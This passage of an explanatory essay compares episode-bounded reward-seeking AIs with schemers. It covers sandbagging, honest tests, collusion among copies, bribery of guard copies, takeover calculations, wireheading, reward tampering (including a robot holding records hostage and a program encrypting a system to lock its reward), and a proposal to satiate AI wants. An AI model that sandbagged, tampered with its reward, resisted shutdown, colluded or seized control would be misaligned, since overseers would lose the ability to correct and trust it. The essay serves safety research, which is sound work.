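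An episode-bounded reward-seeker also differs from a schemer in its incentive to sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it could. In Carlsmith's example, developers want to know whether anyone could break into a certain computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. They can't do it themselves, but they can easily see whether the banana is there. A reward-seeker that can do this will, because the banana earns full reward and failure earns less. A schemer might fail on purpose to hide the ability. Developers can therefore find out what the reward-seeker is able to do and use it for any work whose results they can check.

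Work that developers can't check is a problem with both the reward-seeker and the schemer. Carlsmith compares software written to impress a supervisor who knows nothing about software with software written to embezzle the company's money without the supervisor noticing. A weak supervisor would accept either, but the second does far more damage. The reward-seeker has a reason to produce the first kind of work, and the schemer may produce both. Redwood Research thinks the first kind is the main near-term danger from reward-seekers, because developers may rely on safety research that only looks good. That could end in disaster even if the AI never seeks power.

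Carlsmith holds AIs to a fairly modest standard. He asks whether an AI would seek power in the situations it will really face, and he is mainly interested in the first AIs of roughly human ability. For those, it is enough that developers will not give the AI the opportunity, though that would not be enough for an AI that no one could contain.

He also grants that the contrast with schemers may be smaller in practice. Developers who caught a schemer sabotaging their work could study it and warn others, so a schemer might avoid all misbehaviour until it was almost certain of getting away with it. Until then, it would be about as safe as the reward-seeker.

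### Honest tests

An episode-bounded reward-seeker has little reason to hide that it is one, so developers could use honest tests to detect it. In one such test, they put the AI in an isolated environment, give it real control of its own reward, and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. In another, they give it a task on which dishonest or harmful behaviour really will earn a high score, along with good evidence of this. Carlsmith takes the idea from a 2023 piece by Holden Karnofsky.

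Unlike an honest test, a trap depends on the AI holding a false belief. If developers try to make an AI think that now is a good time to escape, a capable AI may work out that the opportunity is fake. In an honest test the offer is real, so the AI loses nothing by recognising the test.

Suppose an AI expects a score of 0.9 for ordinary good work, and the test offers 1. If the AI cares only about its score in this episode, it accepts. It may know that the developers will retire or retrain it as a result, but that will happen after the episode, so it doesn't affect the AI's choice.

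A schemer also considers what it could gain after the episode ends. Suppose it values what it could do inside the test environment at 10 and control of the world at 1,000,000, and staying hidden preserves a 1 in 10,000 chance of control. Revealing itself would gain it 10 but forfeit an expected 100, so it keeps pretending. Developers can't easily make the test environment more attractive, because they don't know what the schemer wants, and isolated computers may be unable to provide it.

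An AI that accepts is misaligned and would take control of its reward if it could, but its developers now know what it wants and which incentives it will respond to. Carlsmith thinks this would make its behaviour much easier to predict.

The AI also has to believe the offer. It may suspect that the developers will stop it when it tries to take the reward, and then give it a 0. If the full reward is 1, the expected reward for accepting equals the probability that the offer is genuine. An AI that expects 0.9 for good behaviour must therefore be more than 90 per cent sure to accept, while one that expects only 0.2, because the task is very hard, needs to be just over 20 per cent sure. A test with a genuine offer should therefore reveal more when good behaviour would score badly. Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that the AI would not trust the developers, and suggests that they build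 a reputation for honesty. That will be difficult if they also test the AI with fake offers.

Developers can also ruin the test if they respond to its results by training the AI to refuse such offers. The AI may learn only that the offers are dishonest. In that case it will turn down later offers and look much like a schemer from the outside, even though it has no long-term plan.

Acceptance also does not show that reward is the only thing the AI wants. An AI that mainly wants reward but slightly wants long-term power would also accept, because it wants the immediate reward more. Redwood Research points out that even a slight desire for power could lead it to weaken future safeguards when doing so would barely reduce its reward. An AI might not accept because it is a schemer, distrusts the developers, or has no interest in reward. Another possible reason is that it wants developers to keep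 using it, a motive close to reward-seeking that gives it a reason to stay out of trouble.

In current models, it is hard to tell a schemer from an AI that wants only a good grade. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) describes today's reward-seeking as probably a wish to please the grader with no further motive. The researchers had trained models on invented documents about what graders prefer, then checked whether the models' behaviour changed to match. A schemer would also change its behaviour to please a grader, so the results fit both explanations. The paper suggests changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals, which should matter to a schemer but not to an AI that wants only a good grade.

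### A single action as the whole horizon

An AI that wants only the return on its current action should be safer still. Suppose a takeover would require 5,000 actions. An AI that seeks reward over the whole episode could plan all of them itself, because they all serve the same reward. An AI that cares only about its current action is in effect 5,000 agents, which would have to cooperate on the takeover even though none of them cares how the others do.

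The agent might still cooperate across its actions, since sharing the reward afterwards would require giving up almost nothing. But agreeing on how to share it would be harder, because a single action leaves much less room than an entire episode for working out a deal. The agent's safety therefore has the same weak point as that of an AI with many short episodes.

### When the episode is the whole deployment

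An AI's caring only about the current episode is reassuring only if the episode is short. Redwood Research contrasts an AI that gets its reward after building one training exercise with an AI that regards its entire deployment as one episode. The first is very unlikely to disempower humanity before its reward arrives, but the second may have months to do so.

A long episode helps the AI most when the reward comes as a single score at the end. In the earlier hypothetical example, the AI received reward at every step, so it lost much of that reward during a slow attempt to seize control. If it instead received one score at the end of a year, it could spend eleven months on the attempt and lose no reward, as long as it succeeded before the score was due.

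Developers might unintentionally lengthen the episode. They have good reason to train an AI on its real work, because exercises do not teach everything. Redwood Research warns that if developers credit each action with its contribution to the success of the whole deployment, the AI may come to see the deployment as its current task. Its copies would then be working for the same result, so the AI would no longer be selfish or focused on the short term. A copy that only monitors the others might avoid this effect if developers scored it separately.

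An AI's incentive to seize power also depends on the size of its task. Seizing resources might help an AI told to advance the frontier of AI research. If the work is instead split among many AIs, each told to improve one small part of the training process on a small budget, each has much less to gain. The drawback is that the small projects may fit together badly, as they often do in a large bureaucracy. A company that had seen several AIs misbehave on ambitious tasks might accept this drawback, but it would have little reason to before then.

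It is less clear what an episode-bounded reward-seeker would do in a deployment with no training, where its actions earn no reward. It might act on other motives instead. Redwood Research thinks it could well act as though it were still in training, by considering only the possibility that it is being trained. It would then probably imagine an episode like those in its training, and if those lasted two hours, it would have no reason to plan for a year.

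An AI that treats a year's deployment as one episode is still episode-bounded, but it has a year to plan for, so it is not a momentary hedonist in any useful sense. This reply therefore shows how an episode-bounded AI could make long-term plans. It gives no reason to fear an AI that knows its episodes are short.

### When force is surer than goodwill

Redwood Research argues that an AI may take over the world to get a good score on one task if force has become the most reliable way to get that score. It calls this outcome enforcement. People often doubt that an AI would do this for a single score.

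Suppose an AI that leaves matters to people has a probability q of getting its reward r, and an AI that uses force has a probability p of getting the same reward. Using force is better when

p × r > q × r

The reward appears on both sides and cancels, so the condition is that p is greater than q. However small the reward is, the AI will use force if force is more likely to secure it. A small want makes the AI safer only because people can easily satisfy it, which keeps q high. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) gives nearly the same condition. An AI whose small wants people already satisfy will not attempt a takeover unless it thinks the takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to keep satisfying those wants.

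For an AI with ordinary abilities, p is tiny and q is large. If AIs become far more capable than people, p may come close to 1, while q could stay a little lower because people are unpredictable. Redwood Research adds that the arrival of very powerful AI would be chaotic, and the AI might not want to depend on human decisions during that time.

The condition is still not enough for a takeover, because the AI could get the same reward by changing its own score, which is much easier than defeating humanity. Takeover is the better choice only if people would otherwise discover the change and reverse it before the episode ends. People will rarely do that within a two-hour episode.

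The length of that period also affects q. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each week that people will permanently stop giving the AI its reward. An AI that trusts them has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting everything it wants over one week, but only about a 59 per cent chance over ten years. Using force could therefore improve its chances by up to about 41 percentage points if it cares about all ten years, but by at most 0.1 points if it cares about only one week.

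If an AI is 99.95 per cent sure that seizing power would get it the reward, and 99.9 per cent sure that people would give it the reward anyway, force gains it only 0.0005 of the reward. Even a very slight reluctance to harm anyone would outweigh that, so the gain matters only to an AI with no other motives. Redwood Research expects many AIs of this kind to be only partly reward-seeking and otherwise well-meaning, which weakens the argument that they would seize power. The argument is stronger for an AI that is failing at its task. If honest work has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the AI prefers any method with a better chance, and does not mind getting caught later. Redwood Research expects conspicuous attempts of this sort, which would give developers an early warning, though developers in a race might carry on anyway.

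The AI might also misjudge either number. Today's models often take on tasks that are too ambitious for them, possibly because they are overconfident, and an overconfident AI might attempt a takeover that was bound to fail. Or it might underestimate how reliable people are, because it may know that developers control much of what it believes.

Good behaviour in tests would not show that an AI is safe from this motive. In a simulated takeover, the real graders are outside the simulation and will give the AI a low score for taking part, so an AI that knows this and wants a high score will refuse. If it could overpower the real graders, the same desire would give it a reason to seize power. It would have this reason even if it didn't care about the future, as long as it understood where its score comes from.

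An AI that uses force to secure today's score is still a momentary hedonist, if an episode loosely counts as a moment, but one that uses force because people may stop rewarding it next year is a forward-looking hedonist. Most of the uncertainty that makes force attractive is about the future, and Redwood Research finds the argument most convincing for AIs with some long-term version of the goal.

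### Promises from whoever expects to win

An AI that is easy to satisfy is also easy to bribe. Suppose another AI, or a person, is planning a takeover and needs help from the copies of a reward-seeker that guard a company's computers. The plotter can promise each copy a high score afterwards. Redwood Research thinks this promise would probably be credible as long as the takeover looked likely to succeed, because keeping it would take almost none of the winner's resources. The copies would only have to want high scores to have a reason to help, even if they had no ambition to take power themselves.

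How much the promise tempts the guard depends on whether its desire for reward has a limit. Suppose a guard expects a score of 0.95 for doing its job. It thinks the plot has a 50 per cent chance of success and that a successful plotter would keep its word 80 per cent of the time, so it has a 40 per cent chance of getting the promised reward. If the guard has no use for a score above 1, the promise adds at most 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 to its expected score. It will help only if the chance that the developers catch it during the episode and give it a 0 is less than about 2 per cent.

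If there is no limit to how much the guard wants and the plotter promises an extra 10, the promise adds 4, and the guard will help even with an 80 per cent chance of getting caught.

The developers can also make offers. They control the reward now and can give a full score to any guard that reports a bribe. In the limited case, reporting gains the guard 0.05 for certain, which is better than the 0.02 it could hope for from the plotter. In the unlimited case, both sides can promise any number they like, so the guard's choice depends on which side it trusts to keep its promise and expects to be in charge. Redwood Research therefore suggests that developers make their own continued control look likely and good for the AI, and try to train it to respond only to their incentives. They could also delete the records of each guard's work so that nobody could reward it later.

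The plotter usually can't deliver the promised reward until it has taken over. If the guard's episode ends tonight and the takeover is a year away, the promise gives the guard a reason to help only if it cares what happens next year to tonight's score. The guard then wants reward for a single episode but looks a year ahead to get it, as it would if developers could edit its score later. It resembles an expected-pleasure hedonist with only one pleasure to look forward to. A strictly momentary guard would care only about reward it received before its episode ended, which the plotter could offer only if it already had some control over the reward.

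Even without a promise of reward, an AI could guess that whoever ends up in power will reward those who helped, because doing so would take few resources. Redwood Research considers this speculative, and counts an AI that acts on such a guess as effectively a schemer.

Carlsmith has raised a stranger version, in which the AI suspects it is in a simulation run by a future AI that has already taken over and rewards help with takeovers. The reward would then come within the episode, so the idea could influence even a strictly momentary AI. But it would do so only if the AI found the simulation more likely than ordinary training, or expected much more reward from it. Almost everything in the AI's experience points to ordinary training. And if the AI wants only a limited amount of reward, ordinary work may already give it most of that, so it could not expect much more from the simulation.

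### Cooperation between episodes

AIs that each care only about their own episode could carry out a long plan if they cooperated. *Non-myopia stories*, a list of ways a short-sighted AI might come to act like a far-sighted one, includes trade with other AI models. Its running example is an AI rewarded for the number of stamps it collects that day. Monday's AI could help Tuesday's, but it is hard to see what Tuesday's could give in return, because Monday's score has already been recorded, unless someone can still change it.

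Copies of an AI in episodes that run at the same time can help each other more easily, but each has a reason to leave the work to the rest. Suppose ten copies each expect a score of 0.9 and could each get 1 if a joint takeover succeeded. Each copy that helps runs a 2 per cent risk that developers will catch it and give it a 0, which lowers its expected score by 0.018. If nine copies are already helping, the tenth would raise the chance of success from 45 to 50 per cent. This would add only about 0.005 to its own expected score, so it does better by not helping.

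If the winners would reward all ten copies whether or not they helped, the tenth copy gains only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 by helping, so it doesn't help. Every other copy can reason the same way, and the plan fails. If the winners would reward only the copies that helped, the tenth copy gains 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 by helping, which is more than it would expect to lose by taking the risk. But the winners would have to work out who had helped, and Redwood Research expects their judgments might be quite flawed.

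Developers can also disrupt this plan by giving a full score to any copy that reports it. Reporting is then worth 0.1 for certain, twice the most that helping could be worth. Larger plots are also more likely to be discovered. If 100 copies each run a 2 per cent risk of being caught, the chance that developers catch none of them is only about 13 per cent, and one discovery may be enough to stop the rest.

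Even a copy that is willing to help can't be sure that the winners will help it in return. This problem is known as Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is stranded in the desert with no money on him. A driver who is very good at reading people offers to take him to town if he will pay on arrival. The man would love to accept, but once he is in town he will gain nothing by paying. The driver can see that he won't pay, and leaves him in the desert. The copies that take the early risks are in the driver's position. The copy that ends up controlling the reward is like the man in town, with no selfish reason to return the help.

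Whether the man should pay depends partly on how he makes decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the theory judges an option by what it would cause. Paying in town can't cause a lift that has already happened, so a causal reasoner keeps the money. An evidential reasoner also considers what its choice is evidence of. In the ten-copy case, it might think that its copies will probably decide as it does, so its decision to help is good evidence that all ten will help. It then compares a 50 per cent chance of success with no attempt at all, and helps even if the winners would reward everyone equally.

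Redwood Research (2026) expects that an episode-bounded reward-seeker would probably reason causally, because cooperating with other episodes for evidential reasons would sometimes mean giving up reward in the current episode, and training would weaken that habit. This is a good argument about cooperation that reduces reward in training, but it is less convincing about repayment. Repayment requires the winners to give up almost nothing, and training puts very little pressure on a habit that doesn't reduce reward. A general tendency to keep bargains that require little sacrifice might therefore be enough for the copies to trust each other. Redwood Research concludes that very capable AIs probably could pool their efforts, though it would be complicated.

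An AI's copy may have no clear goal once it is free. Suppose an AI secretly starts another copy of itself on computers that nobody monitors. The new copy knows that it is unmonitored and probably believes that nobody will train it, so no reward depends on what it does. It is unclear why it would help the copy that started it. Redwood Research thinks that it might help anyway, out of habit or because the first copy had planned for the problem.

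Copies of an AI that help one another only for reward can still be momentary hedonists if the reward arrives before their own episodes end. Ten copies working on the same afternoon could manage that. In a plot that lasts for months, the early copies must care about changes made to their scores long after they finish their work, so they are forward-looking.

A copy that helps because it cares about the others has changed in a different way, since it no longer wants only its own reward. If the other copies are separate agents, it is slightly altruistic. If they are the same AI at other times, it cares about its own future and has become more like a cumulative reward-seeker.

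## Wireheading: whether an agent that controls its own reward stops or expands

Suppose an AI gains control of its own reward and sets it to the maximum. Some people expect it to stop there, because it already has what it wants. Others expect it to guard the signal for as long as it exists, and to take over the world if that would make the signal safer. Both predictions assume an AI that wants only reward, but they assume different kinds of hedonism. An AI that cares only about current reward, or is satisfied by a limited amount, has no reason to do more. An AI that also counts future reward has a reason to expand if it can always gain by making that future longer or more certain.

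### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach made the case for stopping in a joke he called the Lebowski theorem, which holds that no superintelligent AI "is going to bother with a task that is harder than ...". The name comes from *The Big Lebowski*, a film whose hero, the Dude, prefers bowling and cocktails to work. In *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post about Bach's tweet, an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips foresees how hard that would be and drugs itself so that it no longer cares. Stanisław Lem had a similar idea in his 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which a smart machine first works out whether it would be easier to do its task or to get out of it.

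*The Lebowski Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI clever enough to kill everyone to achieve its goal could more easily bribe someone to change its source code. If its goal were to see smiles, for example, it could feed its own cameras pictures of smiling faces. Such shortcuts are faster than conquering the world and less likely to fail, so the AI would probably take one.

The usual reply, that the AI would know the shortcut doesn't count, is a good one for an AI that wants something other than reward, like Turner's rubbish-collecting AI. A machine that wants to win at chess gains nothing by changing the number that records its wins. But a reward-seeker does want the number. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for sufficiently capable machines, although many people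 thought such machines would avoid it.

A better objection is to the word "harder". One commenter on the LessWrong post asks why anyone should assume that the AI is lazy, and points out that many people pursue goals far harder than getting drugs. Effort matters to a reward-seeker only if it takes time, risks failure or lowers the reward. The argument therefore also requires that the AI have nothing to gain from harder tasks after the hack.

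Whether that is true depends on what the AI counts. Suppose it can hack its reward today, but its developers will notice and switch it off after three days. Or it can spend a month secretly preparing, with no reward, for a takeover that would keep its reward at the maximum for a hundred years. A momentary hedonist hacks its reward today, and so does an AI that has no use for more than two days of maximum reward. A lifetime-sum hedonist compares 3 days with about 36,500, and prefers to prepare if the takeover's chance of success is above about 1 in 12,000. Another commenter argues that an AI that hacks its reward directly will soon be turned off, but if it builds a second AI to look after its reward, it can stay at the maximum "until the sun burns out".

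Bach's theorem may still be literally true of the lifetime-sum hedonist. Setting its reward to the maximum for a moment is easy, but keeping it there for as long as possible could be harder than making paperclips. If "hacking its reward function" means keeping the reward at its maximum for that long, the theorem rules out very little.

An experiment on rats shows what wireheading without foresight looks like. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) cites Olds and Milner, who reported in 1954 that they had put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats quickly became addicted to pressing the button that switched on the current, and even forgot to eat and sleep. A rat that wanted the most pleasure over its whole life would have stopped to eat if it knew that starvation would end its pleasure. The rats may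 not have known this, so the experiment does not prove that rats care only about the present.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gave wireheading a mathematical form. Every observation from the world reaches the agent through a "delusion box", which the agent can program to change the observation. The agents are idealised and have unlimited computing power. They learn how their world works and choose the actions they expect to bring the most of what they value.

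Ring and Orseau compared four such agents, first without any threat to their survival and then in a world that could rewrite their programs.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? | What it does when the world can rewrite its program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward at each step | Yes, to set its reward to 1 | Acts like an agent that wants only to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to fake the observations that would show success | Finds a safe place to use the box, or pursues the real goal |
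| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable | Tries to survive, but cannot see dangers while it uses the box |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out wrong theories of the world | No | Protects itself so that it can go on learning |

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it would learn nothing about the world from being shown what it asked for. No inner signal would satisfy it, so it is not a hedonist in any sense.

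The reinforcement-learning agent is the reward-seeker of the four. Before it uses the box, it has to be sure enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward per step that the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full reward of 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

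P > 1/(2 − r)

If ordinary work gives a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent needs to be two-thirds sure. This threshold does not depend on how many steps the agent looks ahead, so far-sighted and short-sighted agents have the same reason to wirehead.

Ring and Orseau analyse an agent with a "delusion box", which lets it alter its own observations, including its reward. In the case they consider, the agent's program is always either the original, which makes the box report a reward of 1, or a "simpleton", which makes it report 0. An optimal agent that knows its world therefore receives full reward whenever its program is intact and nothing otherwise, so it acts exactly as though its only aim were to survive. Ring and Orseau argue that a real reward-seeker with a delusion box would, under reasonable circumstances, behave in much the same way. It would also be well placed to defend itself, because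 it needs to change only the part of its observations that reports its reward and can still see everything else.

This result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent gives equal weight to every step up to m steps ahead, and none to later steps. If m is 0, the agent considers only its next observation, and has no reason to prevent someone from rewriting its program just after that. If m is 10, it ignores a threat until the threat is 10 steps away, which is too late if a defence takes 20 steps to prepare. The result also depends on the agent always valuing more reward. Each new step can bring another reward of up to 1, but an agent that valued only the first 500 in total would have no reason to preserve itself after receiving them.

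An agent that wants to survive may not want to expand. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways for an agent to reach safety. Their survival agent can also become timid. If an action makes the world delete its program for one step, the agent eventually stops trying that action for good and would never find out if it became harmless. Bostrom's and Cohen's arguments that the agent expands also assume that gathering energy and equipment would make the reward signal safer.

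### Hacks that last

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) classifies the ways an agent can go wrong by where they occur on the path from the world to the reward. In the simplest arrangement, the agent observes the world, and a reward function written by a programmer evaluates the observations and produces the reward signal. The agent can interfere at any of these points. A surveillance system rewarded for low crime might black out its cameras. An agent that receives software updates might design one that replaces its reward function with a function that always gives the maximum. An agent might also overwrite the reward signal directly. If a person gives the reward, the agent could drug, deceive or threaten that person.

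Everitt and Hutter point out that overwriting the reward signal raises the reward only at the current step, whereas changing the reward function may have a lasting effect. An agent that counts future reward has a reason to prefer the lasting change and to stop anyone from undoing it, but a strictly momentary hedonist does not.

In one imagined scenario, a program that looks after a computer system notices that its reward always matches a variable in memory. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then starts encrypting the whole system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again.

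To see how much foresight the encryption needs, suppose that people would otherwise reset the variable after 10 steps and prevent any further tampering. The program gets a reward of 1 for each step that the variable stays high. Encrypting the system takes one step, during which the program gets no reward, but keeps the variable high for good. For a program with a discount factor of γ, encryption is worth the trouble when

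γ + γ¹⁰ > 1

which is true when γ is above about 0.835. An episode-bounded program would encrypt the system only if its episode had more than 11 steps left. A program that cared only about its next reward would raise the variable and leave the system open.

In another of their scenarios, an owner rewards a household robot by remote control. The remote works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends its signal through a secure channel, so the robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage. It breaks one whenever the reward is below the maximum, anybody comes too close, or the power drops at its charging point. Charging itself brings no reward, so the robot guards the outlet only because it counts the reward it could receive later.

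### What remains to want after the hack

An agent that tampers with its reward function may still have a reason to keep working. In an example from a 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. The agent can visit a user who will correct the function, or step on tiles that change it. The optimal agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both, because each extra object still adds to its reward. If it could have set its reward directly to the highest possible value, it would have gained nothing by collecting them.

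An agent could also rewrite its own utility function, the rule by which it judges how good a situation is. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study such agents in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They call an agent "hedonistic" if it judges each future situation by whatever utility function it will have at that time. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives the top mark of 1 to everything. They prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than this, because its total value then reaches the maximum, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, whatever happens on the board.

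They describe two possible outcomes. In the worst case, the agent cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its deluded rewards, and may be hard to stop. In a milder case, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open the exact conditions for each.

Whether the agent resists interference depends partly on its horizon, because an agent that doesn't count later steps has no reason to protect its new utility function. It also depends on how the agent values being off. If being off also gets maximum utility, the agent has no reason to resist a shutdown, though it may still resist anyone who tries to restore the old function. If the agent gets no more utility once it is off, a far-sighted agent will resist both shutdown and restoration.

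The paperclip-maker that drugs itself into no longer caring would have to be hedonistic in this sense. An agent that judges its future by its current utility function would refuse the drug. If the chess program judged this way, it would realise that it would win fewer games if it stopped caring about winning. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly finds that an agent that changes itself only when its present values favour the change will not alter its utility function or how it discounts the future.

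A cumulative reward-seeker could make itself content with a small amount of reward, or stop caring about next year, and either change would leave it with no reason to fight for more. But it has no reason to make either change, because both would lose it reward by its present standard. Similarly, a person who wants to be rich may refuse a pill that would make him happy with what he has.

### Horizon against satiability

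After an agent has hacked its reward, what it does next depends on how far ahead it looks and whether it can have enough.

| Horizon | Satiable | Insatiable |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary | Stops. It has enough now, and later threats do not count. | Stops if the signal has a maximum. If it has none, the agent keeps pushing the signal up but does not guard it. |
| Lifetime | Guards the signal until it has received its total, then stops. | Guards the signal for as long as it can, and expands if that makes the signal safer. |

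Bach's joke holds for both agents in the top row, unless the agent's signal has no maximum. It also holds for the satiable lifetime agent if the hack will bring enough reward before anyone interferes. That agent resembles Epicurus, who thought a complete life gains nothing by lasting longer. Cohen's and Bostrom's arguments concern the insatiable lifetime agent.

An agent with a limit on its reward per step can still be insatiable over its life, just as a person who has enough pleasure each day can want more days. Once Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent uses the delusion box to control its own observations, it always receives the maximum reward of 1. If it weighted all future rewards equally and its life had no fixed end, it would still gain from every extra step.

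Discounting changes this because it also limits total reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and at most 1 unit of reward per step, the total cannot exceed 100, and about 460 steps of secure reward already give the agent 99 per cent of that. An agent guaranteed those steps would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of losing them in order to get reward forever. With a factor of 0.999, it would need about 4,600 guaranteed steps to be equally cautious. Without discounting, an agent that could live for a million steps would give up 460 guaranteed steps for a chance of about 1 in 2,200 at the full million.

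An agent that seeks reward only within the current episode protects a hacked reward signal only until the episode ends. If collecting the reward takes a minute, it needs to protect the signal for only that minute.

Some momentary agents may appear to protect their future. The writer Brian Tomasik describes animals whose present reward comes partly from their beliefs about future reward, such as the relief of feeling safe from predators. Such an AI might build defences because believing itself safe raises its reward now. But if it can control its own signal, it could probably produce that relief without building them, just as Bentham's householder could take a pill instead of running from the fire. A momentary agent would choose whichever brought relief sooner.

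### Paying an AI enough to keep it content

Developers cannot easily choose how much an AI wants, but in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, Mallen proposes that if its wants are small, developers satisfy them before the AI tries to do so itself. Satisfying an AI that wants a high score from a grader requires almost nothing. Even if it wants a real training update based on a high reward, developers could compute the update and never use the resulting model. Mallen estimates that doing this for every output would raise the cost of running the AI by about 70 per cent.

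Mallen compares the desire for reward to hunger. Wanting food is not a moral motive, but it is compatible with being a good person. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they could not eat otherwise, so stable societies try to let people feed themselves honestly. A hungry dog works harder for treats while the trainer is watching and controls the food, but it is less likely to obey when it is out of sight or has found a spilled bag of biscuits. Mallen thinks the most important work that developers want from AIs, such as safety research, is like the work of a dog that is out of sight, because people cannot check it well.

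The procedure has several steps:

1. Take a task of the kind the AI will really do, and fix a neutral outcome for the AI if developers catch it misbehaving, such as no payment. Mallen would not make this outcome as bad as possible, because that would amount to a threat.
2. Choose a satiation fraction, such as 0.99.
3. Look for a payment that makes the AI roughly indifferent between two options. One is the payment for certain, perhaps with a small bonus for doing the task well. The other is a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing the AI wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome. The offers must be real.
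4. Repeat this on other tasks, to learn how the right payment varies.
5. Pay the AI that amount on every task in which it appears to cooperate.

The payment is meant to give the AI 99 per cent of the most it could get, counting the neutral outcome as zero. If the AI trusts the developers to pay with probability t, cooperating is worth 0.99t. An attempt to take over that succeeds with probability p is worth p, assuming that success would bring the AI everything it wants and failure the neutral outcome. The AI should therefore make no attempt as long as

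p < 0.99 × t

If the agent is 90 per cent sure that developers will deliver the promised reward, it needs a chance of success above 89.1 per cent. If it is only 50 per cent sure, the threshold drops to 49.5 per cent. Raising the satiation fraction to 0.999 would then lift the threshold only to just under 50 per cent, so developers would do better to focus on keeping their promises.

Some AIs might prefer the gamble however large the certain payment. For them, Mallen suggests paying with a lottery. An AI that cooperates gets the maximum payment with probability

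0.99 + 0.01 × (its score on the task)

and nothing otherwise. A score of 0.6 gives it a 99.6 per cent chance. An AI that developers catch undermining their control gets no chance at all.

The lottery works only if a takeover would bring the AI no more reward than the developers can offer. Suppose the AI wants as much reward as it can get, and control would bring it 100 times what the developers can offer. An AI that is 90 per cent sure of getting the developers' offer would still attempt a takeover even if its chance of success were just under 1 per cent.

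The AI's horizon raises a similar problem. If an AI could receive reward for a million steps, and its developers plan to retire it after a thousand, full reward until then gives it only 0.1 per cent of what it wants. To reach 99 per cent, they would have to promise full reward for 990,000 steps, and the AI would have to believe them. Mallen's procedure assumes that developers can satisfy the AI separately on each task, as they could with an episode-bounded reward-seeker. Their experiments also become harder if the AI has one want that spans all its tasks, such as having its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stored permanently, because developers can't honestly offer the same permanent storage as a new incentive on each task.

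Mallen tried a small version of the experiment on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, after showing it a draft of the proposal. The task was to explain how the Stamp Act of 1765 mattered to the American Revolution. Claude could choose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 if it did the task well, or a 90 per cent chance of whatever it wanted most, up to a limit of $50. In one attempt, it chose the donation, though it doubted that it had any stable preferences. The gamble's expected value was at most $45, so the donation was the better offer. When Mallen raised the limit to $60 in a second attempt, Claude did the task but refused to choose. A summary of its reasoning included the line "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up."

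Two conversations about one easy question are very little evidence, especially since Claude had just read why its developers might worry about its answer. An AI without such wants would deny having them, but so might one that had learned that developers disapprove of them. Mallen takes the reluctance as a sign of how hard it will be to find out what AIs want, and considers this difficulty the proposal's biggest obstacle.

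Mallen also raises several objections to the idea itself, the most serious being that an AI may hide other, more ambitious wants. If nine-tenths of its motivation is a wish for high scores and one-tenth a wish for power, satisfying the first could leave the second to drive its behaviour. Similarly, a ruler who feeds people who hate him may give them the time and energy to organise a revolt. The comparison is slightly too pessimistic, since the AI would still stop getting rewards if developers caught it, and so would have more to lose than an AI that wanted only power. But developers would need good evidence that almost all the AI's unintended wants are easy to satisfy, which is much harder to get than evidence that some of them are.

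A satisfied AI might also become less useful, because the wish for reward may be what makes it try again after its code has failed the tests for the tenth time. Developers could train it to work hard again, but Mallen worries about "hedonic adaptation", in which this training teaches the AI to want more than it is given. But a pure reward-seeker should still chase the small bonus as hard as ever, so if a satisfied AI becomes lazy, that is some evidence that it was not pursuing reward ruthlessly enough to be dangerous.

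Developers would also see less misbehaviour, so they would have fewer real examples to study and show to the public. They might also wrongly dismiss a warning sign as another harmless desire.

Mallen thinks the proposal best suits early AIs that mostly want to help and cannot yet take over, but whose wish for high scores makes their safety research careless. Once such an AI no longer needs to worry about its score, its wish to help may influence its work more. Mallen does not expect the proposal to restrain vastly more capable systems. Even with complete trust, an AI more than 99 per cent sure of winning would gain by trying to take over. Raising the satiation fraction to 1 would leave an AI that was certain of success with nothing to gain or lose by trying, so some other motive would have to decide.

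## Which kind of reward-seeker training produces, and whether it stays that way

Whether an AI that controls its own reward stops there or keeps expanding depends on how far ahead it looks and whether some amount of reward would satisfy it. Researchers have fairly good evidence that some models in training pay close attention to reward. They know much less about how far ahead those models look, and a model that starts out caring only about the current episode may come to care about later ones.

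### Do current models seek reward?

Watching a model work seldom reveals its goal, because a model that seeks a high score and one that aims to do what its developers intended will act alike as long as the scoring rewards the intended behavior.

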